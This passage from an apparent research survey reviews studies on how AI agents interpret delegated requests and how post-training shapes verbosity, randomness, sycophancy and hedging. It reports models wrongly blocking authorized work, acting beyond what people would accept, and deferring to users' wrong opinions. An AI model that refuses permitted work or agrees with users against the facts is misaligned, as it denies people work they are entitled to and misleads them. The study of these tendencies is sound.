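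A further test suggests that lead agents lack information about their workers. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 advice drawn from earlier runs, and its score on diagnosing software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4 per cent. The advice covered ways to organize the work, practical tips, and the strengths and weaknesses of each worker model. Across four kinds of task, leaving out the notes on worker models lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, more than leaving out either of the other two parts. The advice came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar work.

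## Tests with reworded and ambiguous requests

A lead agent must interpret a request to write a brief, and a worker must then interpret the brief. To test interpretation, researchers can reword a request without changing its meaning and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also give the model an ambiguous sentence and record which reading its answer fits. In either test, a model that understands a request but carries it out badly can appear to have misread it.

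### Literal reading

People often mean more than they literally say. In an example from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex performed at a talent show, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song." Betsy was asked for an opinion and gave no praise, so she probably means that the performance was dull. Linguists call this extra meaning an *implicature*.

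The test offers four interpretations of Betsy's reply: the performance was dull, Alex sang a song, Betsy likes talent shows, or Betsy is in love with Alex. Only one of the three wrong answers is literal. A model that tends to interpret replies literally would pick it much more often than the other two, while a model that guesses would pick all three about equally often.

For *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 messages with an unstated purpose and had 51 people and five models decide whether the writer of each mainly wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. GPT-4o chose the most common human answer for 26 messages, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral 7B for 16, Llama 2 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for 10, which is no better than guessing. For a typical message, about 72 per cent of people chose the most common answer, so the stronger models were close to human readers,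 though all five models are now old. None of the three answers was the literal one, so the test can't show whether a model that misread a message took it too literally or inferred too much.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compares literal and non-literal listeners in teams of agents building a structure from Lego-like blocks. Three "directors" each saw a different side of the target and gave instructions to a "builder", who couldn't see the target. The researchers told some builders to take every message at face value, told others to work through questions about how accurate, relevant and clear each message was, and gave the rest no advice on interpretation.

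When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, teams completed an extra 5.8 per cent of the structure without advice, 6.4 per cent with the face-value prompt and 8.7 per cent with the questions. When GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, the figures were 7.9, 5.9 and 8.4 per cent, in the same order. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini by default interprets another copy of itself literally. They suggest that GPT-5.4-mini writes instructions clear enough for a literal listener, so the questions add little.

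The evidence for this is weak, because each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the questions did not help GPT-4.1-mini when the builder had no tool for testing moves in advance. The harm from having to communicate is much clearer. A single builder who could see every side completed 92 to 93 per cent of the structure. When directors had to pass instructions to a builder, teams completed only 40 to 46 per cent, even though every member could see every side.

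Stronger models still lag behind people when the meaning depends on the situation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people recognized 91 per cent of implicatures in invented conversations and 78 per cent in natural ones. The best model on the invented conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognized 81 per cent, and the best on the natural ones, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized 60 per cent. Models matched people on sentences in which "some" implies "not all", but two models also got all of these items right without seeing the sentence. Their scores may therefore reflect knowledge of what is usually true rather than how they interpret the sentence.

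Models can read an instruction too literally, but they can also read too much into it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on sentences containing "if". People read an ordinary "if" as "only if" more than 88 per cent of the time. For example, they would take "Offer a refund if the customer asks" to mean that customers who don't ask shouldn't get one. When a literal reading competed with a richer one, models tended to choose the literal one. But some models read "if" as "only if" everywhere, even where people would not.

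### How longer reasoning changes "some" and "or"

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much they reason. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning while keeping each model otherwise the same. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. The everyday reading leads to "yes", while the literal reading leads to "no" because the sentence is also true if every boy plays.

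Extra reasoning made 30 of 40 openly available models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Qwen3-32B gave "some" its everyday reading 51 percentage points less often with reasoning on, and GPT-5 did so 21 points less often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Of the other ten open models, four became less literal, five showed no clear change, and one became more literal only when the questions had yes-or-no answers.

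Kou and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately, to find out when the reading changes. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 36 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 52 per cent after 128 tokens and 1 per cent after it had finished reasoning. So it often starts with the everyday reading and drops it after more reasoning.

The change affects only certain kinds of meaning. Someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. Models generally understood such indirect replies as well or better when they reasoned for longer. On one set of these replies, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points.

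An instruction containing "some" or "or" allows more when read literally. A worker told to "answer some of the complaints" could answer all of them, and one told to "phone or email the customer" could do both. Kou and colleagues tested statements rather than instructions, so whether models read instructions the same way is an open question.

Reasoning doesn't shift the newest models in the same direction. It made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some", by 9 and 17 points. It made Claude Sonnet 4.6 21 points less literal about "some" with yes-or-no questions, but 5 points more literal with three options. The question in the three-option version is what follows from the sentence, not what the speaker believes, which may itself lead to a more literal reading. In that version, extra reasoning changed Qwen3.8-27B's readings by no more than 9 points, and by much less at most settings.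 I therefore expect some models, but not all, to take "some" and "or" too literally in a brief.

### Indirect and formal requests

Misreading a request matters more when an agent acts on it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword requests made to email assistants while keeping the facts and the expected result the same. An indirect version conveys the request through a hint, a need or an observation. For instance, "Move the meeting to 3 pm" might become "3 pm would suit me better for the meeting."

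The table shows how much each rewording changed the success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, in percentage points. In the first set of tasks, the model answers questions from an email archive. In the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, it uses tools to carry out requests. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Rewording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
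| Original success rate | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | -3.2* | -22.4* | -10.7* |
| Formal | -1.0 | -13.9* | -12.2* |
| Casual | -1.0 | -4.0 | -0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | -9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | -3.0* | -4.7 | -1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | -8.7 | -8.5* |

Indirect and formal wording mainly caused agents to do less than the user wanted in a study by Chen and colleagues, which counted missed required actions and incorrect actions separately. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that Terra made fell by about 11 percentage points when the request was indirect and 10 points when it was formal. The rate of incorrect actions did not clearly change in either case. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool rose from 0.4 to 12.2 per cent with formal wording.

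One explanation is that rewording makes the main request harder to find. Indirect versions rarely kept the original main verb as the main verb, and formal versions often moved it into a subordinate clause. A lead agent that rewrites a blunt request in polite, formal prose could therefore make its worker do less, even if the meaning stays the same.

Concise wording also lowered success on ToolTalk, where many of the requests were already short. Verbose wording did the most harm with a simple keyword search, where the padding pushed the right email out of the top five results and accuracy on the email questions fell by 26 points. A long brief can therefore lower accuracy even when it adds no false assumption.

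Indirect wording lowered success for all three models on both ToolTalk and the email questions, and five of these six drops were statistically clear. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the original requests, but at least one other model was less sensitive to rewording. Chen and colleagues used a judge model to reject rewordings that changed the request, and two of the researchers confirmed that a sample of 120 kept the original meaning. Only 64 of the 90 indirect versions written for WorkBench passed all the checks, so that comparison covers fewer tasks.

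### Acting, asking or refusing

An agent can show caution by deciding to ask the user or refuse, which is different from adding a hedge to a summary. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this decision with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. For example, if a user says to clean up generated files, the proposed action might be to move a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it, or to delete it permanently.

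Ten models each responded to every scenario five times, and three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. The left half of the table shows how often each model differed from the students' majority choice in either direction. The right half covers 48 of the scenarios. It shows how often each model asked for permission when judging a proposed action, and how often it ended by asking the user when it had to do the task with tools.

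| Model | Acted when people would not | Held back when people would act | Asked when judging | Asked when using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
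| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |

Nine of the ten models were more likely to act when the students would have held back than to hold back when the students would have acted, though for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was tiny. Refusals were rare, at 2 to 9 per cent of choices. We can't conclude from this that models in general are too quick to act. The students are a small reference group, and they split two to one on almost half of the scenarios with a majority label. Pochampally also cites SteerBench-Work, a benchmark in which models wrongly blocked authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

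The models kept to the scope of the request much more strictly than the students did. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 pm, and the user has either requested that move or only asked for a review of calendar conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, each model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer requested the action. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent, so they often accepted a helpful extra step. Since the models rarely acted without a request, their excess boldness must come mostly from other scenarios.

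A model that judges a proposed action strictly may not act as strictly itself. Every model asked the user less often when it had to use tools, even though it could always ask. The tool version also didn't show the proposed action, used a different answer format and didn't mention permission, so we don't know which difference made the models ask less. A company that tests a worker by showing it sample actions could still overestimate how often the worker will check with the user.

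Explicit rules helped, as they did in handoffs. When a written policy determined the right choice, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97 and 100 per cent. In the few cases they got wrong, they asked unnecessary questions.

### Risky words and real consequences

A model might check with the user because an instruction sounds dangerous or because the action could do harm. To tell these reasons apart, Pochampally wrote 24 scenarios that combine risky or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences. In one group, the instruction is to "permanently delete" or "remove" a file, and the file is either a disposable cache file or the user's thesis.

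On average, real consequences changed the rate of acting by 94 percentage points for code changes, about 30 for files and calendars, about 10 for purchases and social posts, and 1 for emails. Risky wording changed it by 1 to 10 points, and never by more than real consequences did in the same group.

However, a risky word made some of the ten models more likely to act and others less likely, and averaging over them can hide this difference. If a lead agent changes "remove" to "permanently delete", we can't predict from this test whether a worker will become more cautious unless we know which model it runs.

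Pochampally wrote a simple rule that asks for information when the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission when it contains one of 14 risk words, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its choice changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 per cent) whose two versions differ in one relevant feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The models' choices changed in 46 to 71 per cent of these pairs. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the meaning of a request, so wording and consequences need separate tests.

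### How much behaviour survives rewording

A user might start a job with a vague instruction such as "have a look at the proposals". *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) studied what agents do when given such open-ended prompts in simulated public services, such as a city dividing up a budget. Across ten models, agents read the records in 97 per cent of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In 32 per cent, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, though it had no way to contact a user.

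Kozachek and Srivastava then tested four rewordings of their open-ended prompts, such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." They ran two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, through four scenarios with each rewording, for 320 runs in total. The rewordings did not change either model's type of outcome. Llama's files were always generic filler, while Qwen's were never filler and contained details that agreed with the records.

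The frequency of these outcomes varied widely. Llama produced something in 30 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another.

Some of this variation may not come from the wording. When the researchers repeated one experiment with the same prompt, Llama's rate rose from 53 to 100 per cent. The stable outcome types are also a coarse measure. Qwen wrote its accurate files in only 5 of the 16 combinations of wording and scenario. In the other 11, it was consistent mainly because it wrote no files that the researchers could classify.

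Studies of larger sets of questions also find that individual answers change while totals stay stable. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model rated how exposed work tasks are to automation. Across three rewordings of the prompt, 84 to 89 per cent of its yes-or-no ratings matched the originals, and 96 to 98 per cent of its ratings on the full scale stayed within one step of the originals.

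*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models questions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording all 285 questions did not reliably change how often the models put the living creature first. This overall rate does not show how many individual choices changed.

Rewording a request can change individual answers while the totals stay stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In the terms used for restatements, the rewording has added noise but not bias. That may be acceptable to a researcher who needs an average, but it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on a single answer.

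Changes don't cancel out when a rewording affects most requests in the same direction, as the indirect and formal versions did for email agents. Changing how the choices are presented can have a similar effect. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including one that described the four choices in the style of a written policy. The largest change between formats in how often a model acted was 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53 for gpt-oss-20b.

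Rewording a prompt can also make the format of a model's answer unusable without changing the decision in it. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a format that other software can read. Most models chose much the same categories with all four versions of the prompt. But the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that contained usable JSON fell from 95 per cent with the original prompt to 15 per cent with one rewording. For Hermes-3, the share stayed above 98 per cent with every version. If a lead agent reworded such a prompt, its worker could choose the right category and still return an answer that the next program can't read.

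### Consistency within and between models

The strongest evidence from these tests is for consistency within a model. Models in DelegationBench made the same choice all five times in 53 per cent (Qwen 3.6 27B) to 94 per cent (Claude Opus 4.8) of scenarios.

A model's overall conduct also seems to stay consistent across ordinary rewordings. DelegationBench includes 16 reworded scenarios. Averaged over the ten models, the choice for a reworded scenario matched the choice for the original 89 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same wording also matched 89 per cent of the time, so rewording caused little change beyond the usual variation between runs. This comparison is rough because the figure for repeated runs covers all 156 scenarios. Some choices depended on the wording. In 11 of the 160 combinations of model and reworded scenario, the rate of acting changed by at least 60 percentage points.

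Consistency between models is weaker. Pochampally took each model's most frequent choice in every scenario and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the four choices, alpha was 0.635, which means the models disagreed a little over a third as often as they would have by chance. The students' alpha was lower, at 0.437, but each student answered once, while each model's choice summarizes five runs.

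Models can agree on which scenarios call for a question without sharing a bias towards or away from caution, so a high alpha would not by itself establish such a bias. The best evidence that models change in the same direction comes from particular situations. All ten models asked questions less often when they had to use tools, and all three email agents did worse with indirect requests. Risky words and longer reasoning about "some" affected different models in different directions, so neither test supports a literal or cautious tendency common to all of them.

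## Models compared before and after post-training

Most of the tests described so far used models that had already been post-trained, so they can't show whether a tendency came from the base model's training text or from post-training. Researchers can tell which by running the same test on one model at different points in its training.

### The stages and how to compare them

Post-training usually begins with supervised examples. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the base model to predict the answers. The model can learn habits that recur in the examples, such as opening every plan with a list of aims.

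In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The classic method trains a reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant so its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

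Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards replaces the raters with a program. The model attempts many problems, and the program rewards attempts that reach the right number or produce code that passes tests. The program doesn't score tone or wording, so training reinforces a habit only when it tends to occur with correct answers.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows the combined effect of all these stages. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after each stage, shows how much changed at each one. Developers seldom release these checkpoints, but the developers of the open model OLMo-2 did. However, the stages come in a fixed order, so a small change at the last one doesn't prove that the same training would have had little effect earlier.

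### Different prompts for different models

Post-training teaches a model a conversation format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model has not learned this format, so researchers often prompt it differently, and an effect of the prompt can then look like an effect of post-training.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident false answers, lists two kinds of prompt for the same factual questions. The base prompt puts two solved examples before the question, answered "George Orwell" and "Paris". The chat prompts have no examples, and the one for Qwen models also tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Both kinds ask for only the name, but the short, firm answers in the base prompt also show the model how to be brief and not hedge, so the examples could account for some of the difference between the two conditions.

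The main test in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) states a wrong opinion in the words "I believe the answer is (B)". In a chat, "I" in the user's turn means the user, but a base model has no settled convention for who "I" is. To compare the base and post-trained models, the researchers changed the sentence to "The answer is (B)" for both, although the post-trained model still received it in chat format.

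Using the same prompt format for both models can also skew the comparison. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one model labelled texts according to a written instruction, and another reconstructed the instruction from the labelled texts alone. With the same format for both, post-trained models scored about 0.035 higher than base models on concepts that language models can convey well or are getting better at conveying, but only 0.008 higher on concepts that models seem unable to convey fully, such as comic voice. Some of these small gains may come from post-trained models having seen many more prompts laid out as instructions.

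Comparisons among later checkpoints avoid most of this trouble, since every checkpoint after the supervised stage has learned the chat format.

### How a taste for longer answers became longer answers

Researchers have traced verbosity through more steps of post-training than any other tendency in this survey, starting with the raters. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) found that people tended to choose the longer reply in a public dataset of human choices between assistants' replies. They then had GPT-4 make the same choices, because developers also use models as cheap raters. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one, because it still tended to pick the longer. On a score based on this gap, GPT-3.5 showed a stronger bias towards longer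 replies (0.43) than GPT-4 did (0.33).

A longer reply may contain more useful information, so people's preference for longer replies is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4's disagreement with human raters is better evidence of a bias, because GPT-4 favoured the longer reply even when the rater had found the shorter one more helpful.

The human preference for longer replies was also slight. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen replies in the same collection were only about 5 per cent longer on average than the rejected ones. In a second collection, of summaries, the difference was about 8 per cent. Yet a small model that they trained with DPO on these choices wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

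A little mathematics shows how this can happen. In the usual set-up, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answers average 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and raters choose an answer that is 40 tokens longer 55 per cent of the time. Under the standard formula for such choices, each extra token is then worth a reward of about 0.005. If lengths follow a bell curve, the average length changes by:

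shift = reward per token × variance of length / β

With β = 0.1, the shift is 0.005 × 1,600 / 0.1 = 80 tokens, so answers double in length even though raters are almost indifferent. With β = 0.5, the shift is only 16 tokens. Park and colleagues also found that smaller values of β produced longer answers. Real lengths don't follow a bell curve, so the formula predicts the direction of the shift better than its size.

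Park and colleagues also trained models with a small penalty for every token. These models' answers stayed much closer in length to the supervised model's. With GPT-4 as judge, their win rates were close to 20 per cent better on dialogue and 15 per cent better on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models with the same average answer length, so better answers did not require the extra words.

### What the reward was paying for

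In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three kinds of task using the classic method, which has a separate reward model. Within each batch of answers, reward was strongly correlated with length, at 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the task. The table shows the results of training on these rewards. A simulated panel of raters compared each model with its supervised version, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

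| Task | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the fourth column by grouping answers of similar length and checking whether training had raised the reward within each group. For general questions, it hardly had, so the overall increase in reward came mainly from longer answers.

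For the last column, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The results almost exactly matched those from the normal reward. Because they changed only the reward, this is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation would be.

This doesn't show that raters care only about length. On general questions, the model trained with the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average and did nearly as well as the one that wrote 230. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave more tokens, 141, but a win rate of only 48 per cent. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways too, perhaps by making them more descriptive. The simulated raters may also have their own length preference.

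Attempts to remove the effect only partly worked. Penalties and stricter limits usually shortened the answers, but the answers were still longer than before preference training, and in some runs the model failed to learn. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation for general questions, but the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Apparently, the reward model had mostly learned to prefer long answers.

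All of these experiments measured answers, and a model that gives longer answers may not write longer restatements. In the telephone-game study, the texts from two models settled at shorter lengths after post-training than before.

### Newer reward models lean the other way

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models still favour longer answers. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The unpadded correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, with or without padding.

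| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer, normal length | Prefers the correct answer, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, but it did well when the correct answer was the long one. The four newer models did worse with the padded answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers.

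"Favouring short answers" slightly overstates the result, because the newer models still preferred a padded correct answer to a shorter wrong one more than half the time. The rewriting prompt also required extra explanation and context for solutions that were already complete, and most users would probably mark such padding down too. Penalising padding becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness, as it often did for the AllenAI model.

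To check whether length was responsible, the researchers removed the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated padded from normal answers. The AllenAI model's score on padded answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, so it seems to have been choosing by length alone.

The reversal may also be limited to certain tasks. On RewardBench2, a varied benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations combine different prompts, some of which need long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, the average correlation across the five models was only 0.10, ignoring sign. They didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so the evidence that rewards affect output still comes from the older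 experiments.

### How wordy assistants are now

If newer reward models penalize padding, newer assistants might be expected to write less. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 assistants available by the end of 2025. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Some are factual questions, such as which planet is the largest, some ask for a single line of code, and some are too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. To score an assistant, YapBench counts the characters in each response beyond the shortest sufficient answer, takes the median for each type of prompt, and averages the three medians.

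GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy, averaging 23 extra characters. GPT-4 averaged 51 and GPT-5.2 averaged 87, which still placed it ninth. When asked about the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and other facts.

Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but across 57 models the correlation with release date was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation and could easily arise by chance. Differences between models and types of prompt matter more. GPT-5.2 added 21 characters to a line of code, about 50 to a fact and 190 to a vague message. GPT-5 added fewer than 9 to a fact, the fewest of any model.

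The vague prompts are the closest match to the problem of silent defaults. The shortest sufficient answer to a row of dots is a question such as "Could you clarify your question?", but many models wrote far more. Borisov and colleagues interpret this as a habit of offering generic help instead of asking for the missing information.

YapBench's score is one-sided because an answer that is too short counts as zero, not as a negative number. The score also ignores correctness. Because YapBench compares finished products, it can't show which stage of training made a model wordy. However, the spread in scores among capable models suggests that developers can control wordiness.

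### Narrower choices at every stage

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide the best stage-by-stage comparison. They asked models to choose at random according to stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Each model answered 200 times in separate calls. They then measured the total-variation distance between the requested probabilities p and the observed frequencies q:

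distance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all options

A perfect match scores 0. A model that always answers A in this example scores ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The comparison used five such requests, including a fair coin flip and a choice among the numbers 1 to 5 with equal odds.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Average distance | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After supervised examples | 0.321 | +0.085 |
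| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | 0.442 | +0.031 |

The base model was already bad at choosing randomly, and every later stage made it worse. Supervised examples and preference training contributed about equally. Three other families also got worse overall, with the average distance rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised, without preference training by reinforcement learning, so raters can't be the only cause. The one clear exception was Llama's 70:30 choice, where post-training reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

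Jang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. To test whether any additional training has this effect, they examined a version of Qwen2.5 with a lot of extra training on code and other text but none on instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model's. To rule out an effect of prompt format, they kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They added varying amounts of the difference between OLMo-2's base and supervised weights to the base model. The distance was 0.236 with none of the difference, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 per cent of it.

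Post-trained models typically fail by repeating the same answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. But when asked to describe a set of probabilities instead of choosing from it, GPT-4o was almost exactly right, with an average distance of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for choosing.

### From narrower choices to fixed defaults

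If post-training makes a model settle on one of several possible answers, it could also make the model fill a gap in a request the same way each time. This is an inference, because Jang and colleagues didn't test instructions with missing details.

Suppose a request doesn't specify a tone, and a base model would reply formally 60 per cent of the time and in a friendly tone 40 per cent. If formal replies score +1 and friendly ones -1, the average is +0.2 and the variance is 0.96. If post-training raises the share of formal replies to 95 per cent, the average rises to +0.9 and the variance falls to 0.19. This change turns a weak, noisy preference into a strong bias, even if no rater preferred formal replies.

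This may help more users than it harms. If 60 per cent of users want a formal reply and the rest want a friendly one, a model that always writes formal replies satisfies 60 per cent of them. A model that wrote formal replies to a random 60 per cent of requests, and friendly replies to the rest, would satisfy only 52 per cent. But with the first model, users who want a friendly reply would get the wrong tone every time, even if they ran the request again.

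Even if a model always interprets one request the same way, it may use a different default for the next. GPT-5, for example, took one book title for a song and another for a film. If models keep their knowledge of the alternatives, as they did with probabilities, a lead agent that always picks one reading might still be able to list the others, and a developer could ask it to do so before it writes a brief.

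### Tendencies amplified or suppressed

Agreement with a user's stated opinion seems to begin in the base model and grow stronger in post-training. Chen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. They chose questions that a model answered correctly until the prompt asserted a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the assertion, then copied one head's output from the run without it into the run with it. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, the head had been helping to carry the assertion's influence.

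Seven of the ten heads that carried the opinion most strongly in Llama-3.1-8B were the same before and after post-training. The ten strongest heads in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, where 1 means that copying a head's output fully restores the original preference. The same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. This growth is probably exaggerated because the heads were selected for their strength after post-training, but a line fitted to all the early heads still shows effects about a third larger after post-training. The average effect of the heads that retrieve the answer itself barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

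These figures describe parts of one small model and don't measure how often it gives in to users. The change of wording also matters, because "The answer is (B)" makes B a likely continuation for a base model even without deference to anyone. Pressure from reward models may amplify the effect. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models that could identify the correct answer on their own still favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

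A model's tendency to agree with users could affect how it restates a request that contains a mistaken belief. If a user asks for replies to the ten oldest complaints and adds "I think they're all about billing", a lead agent might tell its worker to search only the billing complaints. None of these experiments tested that.

Post-training can also suppress a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write ten essays, and counted how often they used markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The base model used it 28 times, or 3.4 times per thousand words, and the post-trained model 5 times, or 0.5 per thousand. The sample is small, and in another of Freeburg's runs the same post-trained model used markdown 1.9 times per thousand words, nearly four times its earlier rate but still below the base model's.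 The base model may also have added headings because it was continuing what looked like a web page.

Freeburg argues that developers push such habits in opposite directions. The base Llama model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained one used none. GPT-4.1 used more than ten per thousand words, and still used about four per thousand when told not to use them. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's base model, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from post-training.

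Stylistic habits might also spread between models through reward models. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlated weakly with how typical a text was of a particular model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. If several developers use reward models with similar biases, their assistants could come to use the same wordings more often.

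### Caution, scope and literal reading

Tests of reward models offer some evidence that post-training discourages hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. Adding the hedge reduced how often reward models preferred the correct answer by an average of 23 percentage points, ranging from 9 for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Even when both answers were wrong, reward models usually preferred the one stated plainly.

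An assistant trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain, which fits the loss of hedges in summaries. But the test covers only short answers to questions with a known solution, and a reward model might score a safety warning or a request for permission differently. DelegationBench recorded few refusals, but it included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training made the assistants refuse too much or too little.

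The evidence on scope comes from comparisons between releases. Newer models often broadened scientific claims more than older ones, but a new release may have a new base model as well as new post-training. LLaMA 3.3 broadened claims more often than LLaMA 2, for example, and either change could be the cause.

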